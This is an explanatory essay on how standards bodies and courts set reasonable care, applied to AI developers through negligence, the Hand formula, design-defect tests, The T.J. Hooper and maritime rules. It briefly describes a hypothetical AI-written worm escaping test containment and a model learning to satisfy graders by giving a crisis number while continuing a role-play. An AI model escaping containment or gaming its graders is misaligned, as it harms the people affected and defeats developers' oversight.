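# Who Decides What Counts as Reasonable Behaviour for AI: Standards Bodies and Courts

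## How standards bodies and courts each decide what is reasonable

Reasonable care is the level of precaution that a sensible person or company would take in the circumstances. Standards bodies and courts both work out what that level is for machines that act with little human direction, such as driverless cars, crewless ships and AI chatbots. Standards bodies do this in advance, through committees that write technical standards by consensus. They include the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the American safety organisation UL and the European pair CEN-CENELEC. A technical standard specifies how to design, test, manage or label something, and nobody has to follow it unless a law or contract makes it binding. Courts get involved after someone is hurt and sues, when a judge or jury decides whether the machine's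 maker or operator should have done more.

Standards bodies and courts often influence each other. Lawyers present standards to juries, and committees rewrite standards after accidents and lawsuits. Most of the relevant court cases are American. Each of the fifty states has its own tort law (the law that lets injured people seek compensation from whoever harmed them), so the same conduct can cost a company millions in one state and nothing in another.

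### The negligence claim

The ordinary tort claim is negligence, a claim that the defendant's carelessness hurt the plaintiff. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) divides it into duty, breach, causation and injury. The plaintiff has to show that each is more likely than not.

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives a hypothetical that can illustrate all four. Researchers at a company are assessing a new AI model and prompt it to write a sophisticated computer worm. The worm escapes the test environment through a weakness in the company's containment measures and damages millions of machines around the world. Suppose the owner of one of those machines sues.

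Duty is usually easy to establish. Everyone owes a general duty not to create unreasonable risks for other people, whether or not they have a contract with them. Courts make exceptions, for instance for a passer-by who fails to rescue a stranger, and Choi thinks some courts might excuse an AI developer from any duty to distant victims it could not have foreseen. The company in the example would struggle to argue that its victims were unforeseeable, because the obvious danger in writing a worm is that it will spread.

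Most of the argument is over breach, where the owner has to show that a reasonable developer would have contained the test better. The standard has been objective since the 1837 English case *Vaughan v. Menlove*, which *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) uses as its starting point. Neighbours repeatedly warned a man that his hayrick was a fire risk. He sincerely thought it was fine, but it caught fire and he had to pay for the buildings it burned. Similarly, as Choi explains, an unpaid hobbyist and a well-paid engineer would both have to know the techniques that a prudent AI modeller knows. Neither would have to know last month's research. A company also cannot simply point to custom, meaning what firms in its industry ordinarily do, because a whole industry can be too lax (the usual authority is the 1932 tugboat case *The T.J. Hooper*).

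Courts apply a more lenient rule to doctors and lawyers, judging them against the established practice of their profession. Where the profession has rival schools of thought, following a minority school is enough. Choi argues that this rule might suit AI developers better than a single standard of reasonableness, since methods are still changing quickly and experts disagree about them. Hurwitz and Lu doubt that courts will extend this rule to AI engineers, who have no licence to lose and no professional body to discipline them. In medicine, those checks are part of the reason courts defer to the profession. Hurwitz and Lu's argument seems stronger, at least until AI engineering has something like a medical board.

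Causation requires that the damage would not have happened but for the carelessness, and that the link between the two is not too remote or unforeseeable. The company might reply that the worm would have beaten any containment then available. It might also argue that the model was an independent actor whose surprising behaviour broke the chain of causation. Choi finds the second reply weak because a developer that releases a volatile system without proper controls remains responsible if the general type of harm was foreseeable, even if the exact way it happened was not. Proof is likely to be the harder problem for the machine's owner. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank login is stolen with the help of an AI system may never learn that AI was involved.

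The last requirement is injury. Bodily harm and property damage count, but lost profits without physical damage usually do not, and emotional distress alone often fails. Risk without harm is never enough. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but has committed no tort. A court therefore cannot hold anyone liable in negligence for a reckless AI test that happened to go well, or for a chatbot that makes public debate slightly worse for everyone.

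### The Hand formula

The best-known answer to how much precaution is enough comes from the federal appeals judge Learned Hand, who had to divide the cost of a sunken barge in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947). In January 1944, the *Anna C* was moored at a Manhattan pier on the Hudson with a cargo of flour. Men from a tug adjusted its mooring lines badly, and it broke loose with five other barges and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller holed it below the waterline. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, the man who was supposed to look after it, had gone ashore the previous afternoon and was still away 21 hours later.

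Was the barge's owner careless to leave it empty? Earlier decisions pointed in all directions, and Hand explained why no general rule was possible. The owner's duty depends on three things: the probability *P* that the barge will break away, the gravity *L* of the resulting loss, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose a $3 million safeguard would prevent an accident that would cost $10 million and has a 0.1 chance of happening without it. The expected loss is 0.1 × $10 million, or $1 million. This is less than the $3 million burden, so the formula does not require the safeguard. It would if the probability rose above 0.3 or the loss rose above $30 million. Most real safeguards only reduce a risk, and for those *P* should be the reduction in the accident's probability. If this safeguard cut the chance of an accident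 from 0.1 to 0.04, it would save an expected $600,000, which is still less than its $3 million cost.

Hand put no numbers into his formula. He observed that the harbour was crowded, that wartime traffic meant barges were constantly being shifted with some haste, and that a bargee must still be allowed ashore at times. He held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight, and the owner lost a third of its compensation for the sinking. Hand left open whether a bargee had to be there at night, and said that if the harbour's custom was otherwise, custom might settle the question.

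So the formula is more useful for organizing an argument than for calculating an answer. Its result also depends heavily on *P*, which nobody observes. A juror who knows that the accident happened may guess that its probability was 0.4, when a careful engineer would have said 0.1 beforehand. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. At the juror's estimate, the expected loss is $4 million, so omitting the $3 million safeguard counts as negligence. A committee writing a standard in advance avoids this bias, but it has to guess at *P* and *L* with fewer accidents to learn from.

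### Defective designs

Someone hurt by a product can also sue under product liability, which in principle depends on whether the product was defective, not on how careful the maker was. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design, like a missing bolt. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger. A design defect affects every unit, and it is the most likely complaint about an AI model because every copy is the same.

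American courts use three tests to decide whether a product's design is defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it poses a danger that an ordinary consumer could not know of and would not accept. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable person would conclude that the probability and seriousness of the harm outweigh the cost of precautions. This test applies Hand's three variables to a product instead of to a person's behaviour. California's courts consider the gravity of the danger, its likelihood, the feasibility of a safer design, the cost of that design, and its drawbacks for the product and the consumer. The third test comes from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. It requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced or avoided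 the harm.

The choice of test can decide a case, because a plaintiff who cannot afford an engineer to design a safer scaffold or chatbot may still be able to tell a jury that the product did something no ordinary user would expect. Whether product liability covers AI models at all is also disputed. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on whether software is a product. The usual answer seemed to be that it was not, unless it came inside a physical object.

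### How a committee writes a standard

A technical standard starts with a proposal and a committee. At ISO, national standards bodies vote on whether to take up the project, and a working group of experts writes a draft. The committee circulates drafts and answers comments until it reaches consensus, which ISO defines as no important interest sustaining its opposition on a substantial issue, even if support is not unanimous. The national members then have twelve weeks to vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from countries taking part in the committee are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Members review each published standard at least every five years and confirm, revise or withdraw it. At IEEE, the voters are individuals or companies, and a draft passes if 75 per cent of the group return ballots and 75 per cent of those who vote approve it.

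Voting rules reveal little about who writes a standard. In *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, a Pennsylvania Supreme Court case about a scaffold, the judge Donohue (2023) described how one was written, drawing on a Minnesota federal court's findings about the American standard for portable metal ladders. A trade association of ladder manufacturers and suppliers paid for the production of the standard, which was issued under the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). The committee consisted of makers, users, and others such as insurers and specialists, and none of these three groups could hold more than a third of the seats. Once the committee approved a text, ANSI put it out for public comment. After publication, the manufacturers tested their own ladders and declared their own compliance, on what the court called an honour system, and the standard included a recommendation to read its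 requirements liberally.

The ladder standard started from existing designs and materials, and the Minnesota court concluded that the committee had not meant its rule on rung width to exclude a category of ladders that companies on the committee were already making. Many standards are probably written this way. The people who know most about ladders work for ladder companies, and they are unlikely to vote for a rule that bars their own products. Regulatory capture, in which a rule-making process comes to favour the firms it is meant to constrain, can therefore happen without anyone acting improperly, simply because industry experts sit on the committee and sensibly want to stay close to existing practice.

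Courts have considered how standards are developed, but they have not all drawn the same conclusion. In two of the cases that Hurwitz and Lu collected, a federal court in Georgia treated ISO's development process as a reason to trust its standards, while a Wisconsin court stressed that an ANSI standard was for voluntary use and noted evidence that its committee was not a broad cross-section.

### What AI standards look like

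Hurwitz and Lu sort the standards the AI field has produced so far into four kinds, and they include documents that no standards body has approved.

Process and management standards cover how an organisation identifies risks, tests its systems, records its decisions and follows up incidents. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary guidance on these processes. ISO/IEC 42001 is more formal, and an outside auditor can certify a company against it. Technical performance and testing standards cover how to measure robustness, bias, safety or security. Developers still publish much of this work themselves, in documents such as system cards and reports on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Deployment and operational standards cover guardrails, monitoring, age checks, channels for user reports and human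 oversight for systems in use. Labelling and marketing standards limit what a company may call its product or claim about it.

A company can satisfy a process standard and still ship something dangerous. NIST's framework lists broad aims such as safety, fairness and explainability, but leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. Choi adds that NIST acknowledges in the framework a lack of consensus on how to measure these things reliably. A ladder standard sets a minimum rung width, whereas AI standards so far mostly instruct companies to choose their own thresholds and record their reasons.

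Railways had years of accidents and lawsuits before a trade association wrote standards for couplers and brakes, and Congress made such standards law only later. With AI, governments and companies want the standards first. Hurwitz and Lu call this historically unusual, though they acknowledge in a footnote that the general pattern is their intuition. If they are right, it matters a good deal in court. Judges give weight to custom and standards largely because these reflect experience, and a standard written before the accidents reflects little of it.

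### Four ways into court

Most often, a standard is used as evidence. A lawyer or expert witness tells the jury whether the company followed it, and the jury decides how much weight to give that. Hurwitz and Lu repeatedly use a 2022 case against a Michigan electric utility, in which the court accepted both the national electrical safety code and the company's internal rules as relevant to due care but treated neither as binding.

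How a court treats a standard published after the conduct in dispute depends heavily on what the lawyer wants to prove with it. In *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let a plaintiff use an ANSI standard that came out after the machine was made, because the plaintiff offered it to show that a more stable design was feasible. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), the Mississippi Supreme Court refused to infer from a 1975 IEEE standard what the industry had known in 1974. So a later standard can help to show what a company could have done, but it is poor proof of what the company ought to have known. This distinction will come up often with AI, because developers update their systems every few weeks. If a developer releases a safety patch a month after a death, the patch looks like proof that the fix was possible, and the developer will answer that it should not be punished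 for making the fix.

A standard also has to apply to the person it is used against. An Ohio court excluded a hammer standard from evidence because it contained advice to users, and jurors might have thought the standard legally bound the injured man. Hurwitz and Lu expect constant argument over which standard applies to which company when one company trains an AI product, a second builds it into an app and a third offers it to customers.

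A safety statute or regulation carries more force than a voluntary standard. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking one can by itself count as a failure of reasonable care, if the rule was meant to protect this kind of person from this kind of harm. The textbook example is driving at night without the lights that a statute requires. *Brown v. Shyne*, a 1926 New York case, shows the doctrine's limits. A patient sued a practitioner who had treated her without a licence, which broke the law but did not show that the treatment was careless. A voluntary standard can have the force of a statute or regulation only if a legislature or an agency has written it into law. Even then, although breaking the rule counts heavily against a company, following it is no defence if a reasonable company would have done more.

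Legislatures can give compliance with a standard more weight in court. A safe harbour protects a firm from some liability if it complied with a named standard or process. A presumption is milder, because the injured person can try to overcome it. Michigan has had both. One statute presumed a manufacturer not liable if its product met the relevant federal safety standards. Another, as the state's supreme court read it in 2003, made approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) close to a complete defence for drug companies. In Texas, a plaintiff can defeat the presumption for cars that meet federal standards by showing that a standard was inadequate to protect the public, so the jury ends up judging the standard as well as the car. The European Union's presumption of conformity works differently. A company that follows a harmonised standard (one written at the European Commission's request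 to support an EU law) is presumed to satisfy the matching parts of that law, but the presumption does not itself settle a claim for compensation.

Preemption is the strongest of these. US federal law displaces state law, including state tort claims, and where this happens the jury never decides whether the company was careless. Congress can preempt claims expressly, or a court can find that a claim conflicts with a federal rule's purpose. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the plaintiff argued that a 1987 car should have had a driver's airbag. The federal standard deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint, and the Supreme Court held that a verdict requiring airbags would defeat that purpose. But detailed regulation alone is not enough to preempt a claim. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the same court allowed a claim over a drug's label even though the FDA regulates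 drug labels. For medical devices it has ruled both ways, allowing claims in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) and barring them in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008).

### What happened in 107 cases

Hurwitz and Lu come closest to establishing how often following a standard protects a defendant from liability. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for strings such as "industry standard" in the same sentence as "liability", "IEEE" within five words of "standard", and phrases from design-defect law, such as "feasible alternative design", together with terms such as "ANSI". From the results, they kept the 107 decisions that discussed in substance why a standard mattered. They conclude that compliance is almost never conclusive, and that non-compliance is rarely enough by itself to make a defendant liable. The exceptions are mostly the ones described above, where a legislature has attached a presumption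 or federal law has displaced the claim.

"Almost never" is an interpretation of the cases, not a measured rate, because the article does not count how many defendants won after showing compliance. The sample leaves out unreported decisions. It would also miss a dispute that settled early because the company had plainly followed the standard, since there would be no court opinion. The article itself describes the sample as too small for statistical analysis and as a mix of many jurisdictions.

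The way the article was drafted also calls for some caution. A research assistant and one of the authors summarised the cases, outlined the argument and gave this material to ChatGPT. It looked for further patterns and wrote a first draft of the survey and the part on AI, which the author then revised. The prompts included warnings that at least one citation was wrong, but at least one error remains in a footnote, which combines a Pennsylvania decision and a New York federal decision into a single case with a Michigan citation. Hurwitz and Lu have posted their dataset with the article, so others can check it.

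Still, the main finding is reliable enough, because it agrees with what lawyers had long said on other grounds. Van der Merwe and colleagues, writing two years earlier, describe compliance with regulations as usually necessary to escape liability but not sufficient. An ISO certificate may therefore not protect an AI company from liability. It will help the company's expert witness sound credible, but the jury may still decide that the certificate covered the wrong risk.

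### The scaffold case

Pennsylvania courts go further and often exclude the certificate from evidence. Michael Sullivan fell through the platform of a six-foot mobile scaffold when it gave way. He argued that the design was defective because a user could knock aside the two spring-loaded pins holding the platform in place during normal work without noticing. The trial judge did not let an expert for Werner, the manufacturer, testify that the design met ANSI's standard and the rules of OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency. During deliberations the jurors asked whether OSHA inspects every product on the market, and the judge told them not to consider OSHA at all. When they asked to examine the scaffold, counsel first covered its ANSI and OSHA stickers with exhibit labels. The jury awarded $2.5 million in damages.

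Pennsylvania's supreme court upheld the verdict in December 2023. In the lead opinion in *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, Mundy (2023) reasoned that product liability in the state applies even to a seller who took "all possible care". Mundy also reasoned that evidence of compliance with a standard distracts the jury from the product, because it concerns the manufacturer's conduct and the opinion of the organisation that wrote the standard. Werner could not tell the jury that ANSI approved of the pins, though it could presumably still have shown how strong they were or how they worked.

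Chief Justice Todd (2023) dissented in the same case, with one colleague. She thought that a manufacturer's design choices cannot be separated from the character of the resulting product, and that an industry's safety practices can help a jury judge whether an alternative design was feasible and what it would have cost. She also objected that injured plaintiffs in Pennsylvania may use a product's *failure* to meet a standard, so evidence about standards is treated as relevant only when it helps the plaintiff. Citing a brief by the Product Liability Advisory Council, which supported the manufacturer, she wrote that 44 states admit evidence of compliance with government standards, 46 admit evidence of compliance with industry standards, and only Montana shares Pennsylvania's rule. Sullivan's lawyers answered that they could find only fourteen other states whose highest courts had allowed such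 evidence, and then only under certain circumstances.

Only three of the six justices supported the lead opinion, although Hurwitz and Lu present its rule as the court's holding. Donohue, the fourth vote, agreed with the result for a narrower reason, which was that Werner had never shown the trial judge the standard or explained who wrote it and what they had considered. The law firm Faegre Drinker noted in *Pennsylvania Stays in a Minority of Two States in Prohibiting Evidence* that this leaves the rule uncertain.

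Donohue's reason is the most useful of the three, and it applies well beyond scaffolds. If a committee weighed the likelihood of an injury against the cost of a better pin, its conclusion bears directly on what a jury has to decide under the risk-utility test. But if the committee wrote down what its members were already selling, compliance shows only that a product follows industry custom, which has never been a full defence. The acronym on a product's label doesn't show which of these the committee did, so an AI developer that wants credit for following a standard would do well to have the committee's reasoning available.

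### When each route works better

Economists' standard way to compare rules set in advance with lawsuits afterwards uses four conditions from Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984).

One condition is who knows more about the risks. If companies understand their risks and the cost of reducing them better than a regulator does, liability works well because it lets them choose their precautions and makes them pay for the harm they cause. If the regulator knows more, rules are better. Another condition is whether the company could pay. Imagine a firm with $50 million in assets that runs a 1-in-100 risk of doing $1 billion of harm, and could remove the risk for $2 million. The expected harm is $10 million, so the Hand formula requires the safeguard. But no court can collect more than $50 million, so the firm's expected bill is only $500,000, and on purely financial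 grounds it would skip the safeguard. Regulation also works better where victims are unlikely to sue because the harm is spread thinly, takes years to appear or is hard to trace. The last condition, administrative cost, tends to favour liability because courts act only when something goes wrong, while inspectors have to visit everybody. Shavell concluded that neither is good enough alone for many risks and that using both makes sense.

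This scheme gives no clear answer for AI developers. They know far more about their models than any agency, which favours liability. But the worst harms they might cause exceed what they could pay, and many smaller ones are hard to trace, which favours rules. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they had to pick one, with tort law filling the gap until regulation exists and supporting it afterwards. They add that many courts in many states are harder for an industry to influence than one agency. They also note that courts can adapt to the newest technology case by case, but a lawsuit can take years or even decades, and most claims settle before any judge has said what reasonable care required.

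Technical standards fall between Shavell's two options. Companies bring their knowledge directly to the committee, which addresses his first condition better than an agency could. A voluntary standard does nothing about firms' ability to pay or the chance of a lawsuit, since a firm that expects to avoid paying for harm can also ignore the standard. It needs the backing of a regulator, an insurer, a customer or a court.

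### From a norm to a model's behaviour

A verdict or a standard changes a chatbot only when the developer acts on it. Typically the developer first adds a rule to its behavioural specification, the written description of how the model should act. The rule might require the model to drop a role-play and offer a crisis line when a user talks about suicide. Staff, or another model working from the specification, write sample conversations in which the assistant does this, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. The model then produces many answers of its own, human raters or a grading model score them against the specification, and further training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Before release, testers try the model on conversations that were not in the training data, including long ones and ones where the user pushes back, and the developer decides what failure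 rate is low enough to ship. Some norms, such as age checks and monitoring, are handled by ordinary software around the model instead of by training. Training can also miss the purpose of a rule. If graders reward any answer that contains the crisis line's number, the model may learn to give the number and continue the role-play. When the developer accepts a failure rate, it is making a judgement about reasonable care, and a jury may later make that judgement again when it considers a particular failure.

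## The T.J. Hooper: a court rejects an industry's custom

Companies accused of carelessness often answer that everyone else in their industry does the same. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a case about two tugs without working radios, Judge Learned Hand (1932) replied that a whole industry can be too slow to take a precaution. American courts still quote that reply, and Hand later devised the Hand formula. Whether the tug industry had been slow is less clear than the case's reputation suggests.

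### The storm

On the afternoon of March 7, 1928, six tugs headed north from the Virginia Capes, each towing three loaded barges. The next day a government station at Arlington broadcast a forecast of increasing easterly winds. Four of the tugs took shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. The three of their masters who testified had all heard radio forecasts, although two admitted that seeing other tugs go in had also influenced them. The *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, which belonged to the Eastern Transportation Company, passed the breakwater around midnight in fair weather. By noon they were in a gale near Atlantic City, too far on to turn back safely. The last barge in each of their tows sank on March 10, after its crew had got off.

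Both tugs had radios, but these belonged to the masters. The *Hooper*'s was practically useless even before the voyage began, and the *Montrose*'s was home-made and in poor order. The master of the *Montrose* said he would certainly have taken shelter if he had heard the forecast. The master of the *Hooper* said he quite likely would have, but later qualified this.

The owners of the coal sued the barge company, and the barge company sued the tugs. The barges were themselves in bad condition. One had been leaking at least a foot of water a day before it left port, and the pumps failed on both. Eastern would therefore owe only half the value of the lost barges, and only if it was at fault for not supplying radios. No statute required radios on tugs like these.

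### What the two judges decided

In *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp*, the trial judge, Coxe, ruled against Eastern because it had fallen below the industry's custom. He reasoned that a seaworthy vessel must carry new devices once they have proved themselves and come into common use. A captain called by the tugs' own side had testified that 90 per cent of coastwise tugs had radios, and that he considered one necessary equipment. Many of the sets belonged to the masters, but Coxe did not think this mattered. Radio use was almost universal, so he held that the owner had a duty to supply a working set.

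Hand upheld the result on appeal but disagreed about the custom. He found that only one line supplied its tugs with radios, while the other owners left the matter to their crews. This is compatible with the trial court's finding, since most tugs may have carried a radio even if few owners had paid for one or checked that it worked.

He then gave two reasons for holding Eastern liable. The narrower one, which was enough to settle the case, was that there was no custom. Some tugs had radios and some did not, and when some people in a trade think a device necessary, a court can decide that they were right and the others too slack. The broader reason was that common practice is usually reasonable but never defines what is reasonable, because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting available devices. Courts make the final decision, and some precautions are so important that omitting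 them is inexcusable even if the whole trade does it.

Later courts mostly quote Hand's broader reason, although he did not need it to decide the case. Hurwitz and Lu say the industry's custom was to do without radios, but neither judge found such a custom.

Hand said more about why the tug owners should have bought radios than about why a whole industry had lagged. A suitable set cost little, was reasonably reliable if maintained, and could receive forecasts twice a day. A tug pulling heavy barges strung out over half a mile could not manoeuvre easily, so it needed the warning more than a sturdier ship did. Hand would write this comparison of burden and risk as a formula fifteen years later, but it doesn't explain why people who made their living from tugs had not already made the same comparison. The only explanation he hinted at was that the owners relied on their crews, so far as they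 relied on anything.

### Would a market leave out a cheap radio?

The best-known attack on the decision is by the legal scholar Richard Epstein, whose *The Path to the T. J. Hooper* (1992) traced the history of custom in tort law. According to the summary in Hemel's *Tort Law as a Public Good* (2016), Epstein argued that Hand misread the facts, since at least 90 per cent of East Coast tugs had radios, and took earlier cases out of context to write "a populist manifesto for the tort law".

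William Landes and Richard Posner give the simplest version of the economic objection, which Hemel also quotes. The victims in this case were the tug's customers, and a barge owner who could lose a barge should be willing to pay extra for a tug with a radio. If the radio costs much less than the losses it prevents, a tug owner can install one, raise the price and make a profit. Landes and Posner therefore found it "impossible to understand" how a worthwhile device could fail to become customary. Posner repeated the argument as a federal judge in *Rodi Yachts v. National Marine* (1993), but limited it to victims who deal with the company. Someone hit by a stranger's car never had a chance to bargain over its brakes. Epstein likewise relies on custom chiefly where the parties have a contract, and in *Some Reflections on Custom in the IP Universe* he still defended it in a wide range of tort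 and contract disputes.

The factual criticism does not help Eastern. If nine tugs in ten had radios, the company was behind its own industry and deserved to lose for Coxe's reason. But the case would then be a poor example of an industry that lagged, because the market would have done roughly what Landes and Posner predict. The nine-in-ten figure is shaky, though, because Coxe took it from one captain's testimony.

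Hemel has the best reply to the economic objection, which is that nobody may know whether a precaution is worthwhile, and finding out may not pay. In his example, a radio costs 7. Without it, a tug owner has a 1 in 100 chance of losing property worth 1,000, an expected loss of 10. The radio will cut that loss either to 1 or only to 9, and the owner thinks these equally likely. The expected saving is

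0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5,

which is less than the radio's price. A study costing 2 would reveal which it is. But if the owner pays for the study and buys a radio only if the result is good, the total expected cost is

2 + 0.5 × (7 + 1) + 0.5 × 10 = 11,

compared with 10 for doing nothing. So a sensible owner does nothing.

Now suppose there are 100 such tugs, each with a different owner. The study has an even chance of showing a net saving of 2 per tug, so on average it is worth 1 per tug, or 100 in total. It still costs only 2, but each owner would rather wait for somebody else to pay. A lawsuit changes this because a plaintiff who has lost 1,000, and has an even chance that the study will support the claim, will spend 2 on it. Every other owner can then learn the result from the published judgment.

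Hemel concedes that most cases settle, that a verdict may not show what the jury thought of the precaution, and that juries make mistakes. He also admits that radios are an awkward example because their benefits were so obvious. A better one is a 1996 case about a sweatshirt that caught fire too easily. The manufacturer pointed to a government standard that accepted fabrics if flames took at least four seconds to spread. No one can know by intuition whether four seconds is better than three or five, and a regional clothing company had little reason to pay to find out.

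This argument seems right for industries with many small firms. It is weaker where a few large companies dominate, because each has enough at stake to do its own research. But Hemel notes that such companies may face too little competition for anyone to trust their customs.

### Why doctors kept the opposite rule

Medicine is the main exception to Hand's rule. Pearson wrote in *The Role of Custom in Medical Malpractice Cases* that, almost everywhere in the United States, doctors were negligent only if they lacked or failed to use the skill and care common among reputable, average doctors of the same school of practice. Some states have since moved towards a standard of ordinary reasonableness, but courts in most of those states still decide many cases by custom.

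The usual justification is that jurors can't easily tell bad treatment from bad luck. Patients are often seriously ill already, and even a reasonable operation can kill someone, so courts rely on other doctors to explain what a competent one would have done. Courts also have some reason to trust what doctors ordinarily do because doctors, unlike tug owners, are subject to licensing and discipline, train for years, and have a professional duty to put the patient first.

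This trust can be misplaced. Drug companies influence medical education and research, and through them what doctors customarily prescribe. Under a custom rule, a company that changes prescribing habits also changes what counts as careful treatment, so it can capture the standard without having to influence a committee.

Courts have influenced medical custom too. Wilhelm Röntgen demonstrated medical X-rays in 1895, and Hurwitz and Lu recount that many cautious doctors at first thought them more of a toy than a tool. Judges began admitting X-ray photographs as evidence in 1897. Surgeons were soon advised to take X-rays in difficult cases, if only to protect themselves in court, and doing so became standard practice.

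Courts occasionally overrule a profession. Syfert's *The T.J. Hooper*, an online copy of the opinion with a list of later cases that cite it, describes one example, *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Eye specialists in Washington state did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma. The state's supreme court held that omitting the simple pressure test was negligent, regardless of what the profession thought.

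### Does custom penalise new technology?

Epstein complained that courts trust custom too little. In *Torts and Innovation* (2008), Parchomovsky and Stein make the opposite complaint, that courts rely on custom so heavily that they discourage people from inventing anything better.

Parchomovsky and Stein imagine a doctor called Jane who finds a new way to stabilise the heads of people with back injuries after car accidents. Out of every 1,000 patients, her method leaves 20 with permanent spinal damage. The customary method costs the same and injures 50. Yet Jane might have to compensate all 20, while doctors who used the old method could defend themselves by pointing to custom and pay nobody, so she may well decide to keep using the old method.

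Rules of evidence make this worse. Courts sometimes let a jury infer carelessness from an unusual accident, and a defendant who took the conventional precautions can escape that inference more easily. Many states also exclude expert testimony that falls outside the scientific consensus, which is a problem for anyone whose method is new. Parchomovsky and Stein expect inventors to settle for small improvements on existing technology, or to develop new products and never sell them.

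If courts applied Hand's rule strictly, Jane could win by proving that the new method's rate is 2 per cent and the old method's is 5, and doctors still using the old method would eventually have to justify it. Parchomovsky and Stein propose two reforms. The first, which is close to Hand's rule, is to end custom's privileged status and compare costs and benefits directly. The second is to treat good innovations as if they were already customary. Their argument is therefore strongest against the malpractice rule.

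It still has some force in ordinary negligence cases, where they argue that courts presume a defendant careless for departing from a safety custom. Hand was dealing with a company that had done too little, so he did not need to say how courts should treat one that tried something different. His reasoning ought to protect such a company, but the company would have to convince a jury with a much shorter safety record than its competitors have. *Torts v. Technology* (2016) gives a more optimistic account of American law, which it says spares innovators from liability for hidden risks that nobody could have known about. That would not help Jane, who knows about the 2 per cent. An AI developer with an unconventional safeguard is in much the same position, and would want to test it against the usual one on the same cases before release.

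### When no competitor had the safeguard

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that runs the refrigeration in food warehouses. The agent misreads a sensor and turns off the compressors, and $500,000 of food spoils. The food's owner argues that the agent should have asked a person before shutting anything down. The developer replies that no competing product did. Hurwitz and Lu expect that in many AI cases, plaintiffs will likewise point to a missing safeguard and defendants will answer that no accepted standard required it.

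The developer is in a better position than Eastern was, because at least one tug line had supplied radios and Hand could say that some in the trade had seen the need. Here the plaintiff has to rely on Hand's broader reason and persuade the court that the whole industry was wrong. Judges are reluctant to reach that conclusion, and in *Sullivan v. Vernay Products* (1996), another case on Syfert's list, a federal appeals court warned against finding that a whole trade had lagged without good reason. The plaintiff's task would be easier if the developer already required confirmation in another product, because courts can treat a departure from a company's own safety practice as evidence of negligence, as Hurwitz and Lu note.

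The developer gets little help from the market argument. The developer's customer is the warehouse, which could have asked for a confirmation step and paid for it, but the food's owner had no dealings with the developer.

So the case would depend on the facts about the safeguard, including its cost. Suppose the confirmation step would cut the yearly chance of this accident at each warehouse from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500. That reduction of 0.008 saves an expected $4,000 a year. If the step costs $1,000 a year, including the time staff spend answering requests, leaving it out is hard to defend. If the agent would interrupt people so often that the step costs $10,000 a year, the developer has a good argument for leaving it out, even if every competitor has added it.

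The safeguard must also have been available. Asking for confirmation is an old idea in software, so the developer could hardly call it untested just because rival AI products lacked it. The developer would have a stronger case for omitting a detector that spots a confused model before it acts, if that detector had worked only in a laboratory.

Courts have to judge a safeguard's cost and availability at the time of the conduct, which is easy to get wrong. Hand wrote in July 1932 that a suitable radio "can now be got at small cost", but the tugs had sailed in March 1928. Coxe was more careful and asked what radio was like when they sailed. AI changes a great deal in four years, and a safeguard that is cheap by the time of the trial may have been expensive or unknown when the developer released the product.

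The developer's knowledge of the danger matters just as much. Its defence would be much weaker if its test logs recorded the agent misreading sensors, or if an engineer had sent a message proposing the confirmation step. If nobody could have foreseen the fault, leaving out the safeguard was probably not negligent.

Finally, the plaintiff has to show that the safeguard would have worked. The tug masters more or less conceded this when they said what they would have done with a forecast. In the warehouse, the answer may depend on the night staff. If they approve every request without reading it, the food would have spoiled anyway, and the developer could win even if it was careless.

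## Collision rules at sea and ships without a crew

No statute required the tugs in *The T.J. Hooper* to carry radios, so the judges had to decide for themselves what a careful owner would have done. For collisions between ships, courts start from a written code, the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs). The COLREGs come from a 1972 convention, took effect in 1977, and bind the ships of every country that has ratified the convention. The organisation that developed them, now called the International Maritime Organization (IMO), is a United Nations agency whose members are governments. Although the COLREGs are law, the IMO writes its rules in committees, as a standards body does.

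### A written code that relies on judgement

A few of the rules are exact. For example, a ship counts as overtaking if it approaches another from more than 22.5 degrees behind the line straight out from the other ship's side. The rules that matter most in a near-collision are much looser.

Rule 6 in NOAA's *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules*, the American government's edition, requires every ship to keep to a safe speed at all times, so that it can act effectively and stop within a distance "appropriate to the prevailing circumstances and conditions". The rule lists what to consider, including visibility, traffic, the ship's stopping distance, wind, current and the limits of its radar, but it gives no figure in knots. The U.S. Coast Guard (1973) explained that the previous rules, from 1960, required a moderate speed in fog and had no speed rule for clear weather.

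Rule 8 requires a ship at risk of collision to act decisively, in ample time and with good seamanship. Any change of course or speed should be large enough for the other ship to notice by eye or on radar, so ships should avoid a series of small changes. The ships must pass at a safe distance, which the rule does not define.

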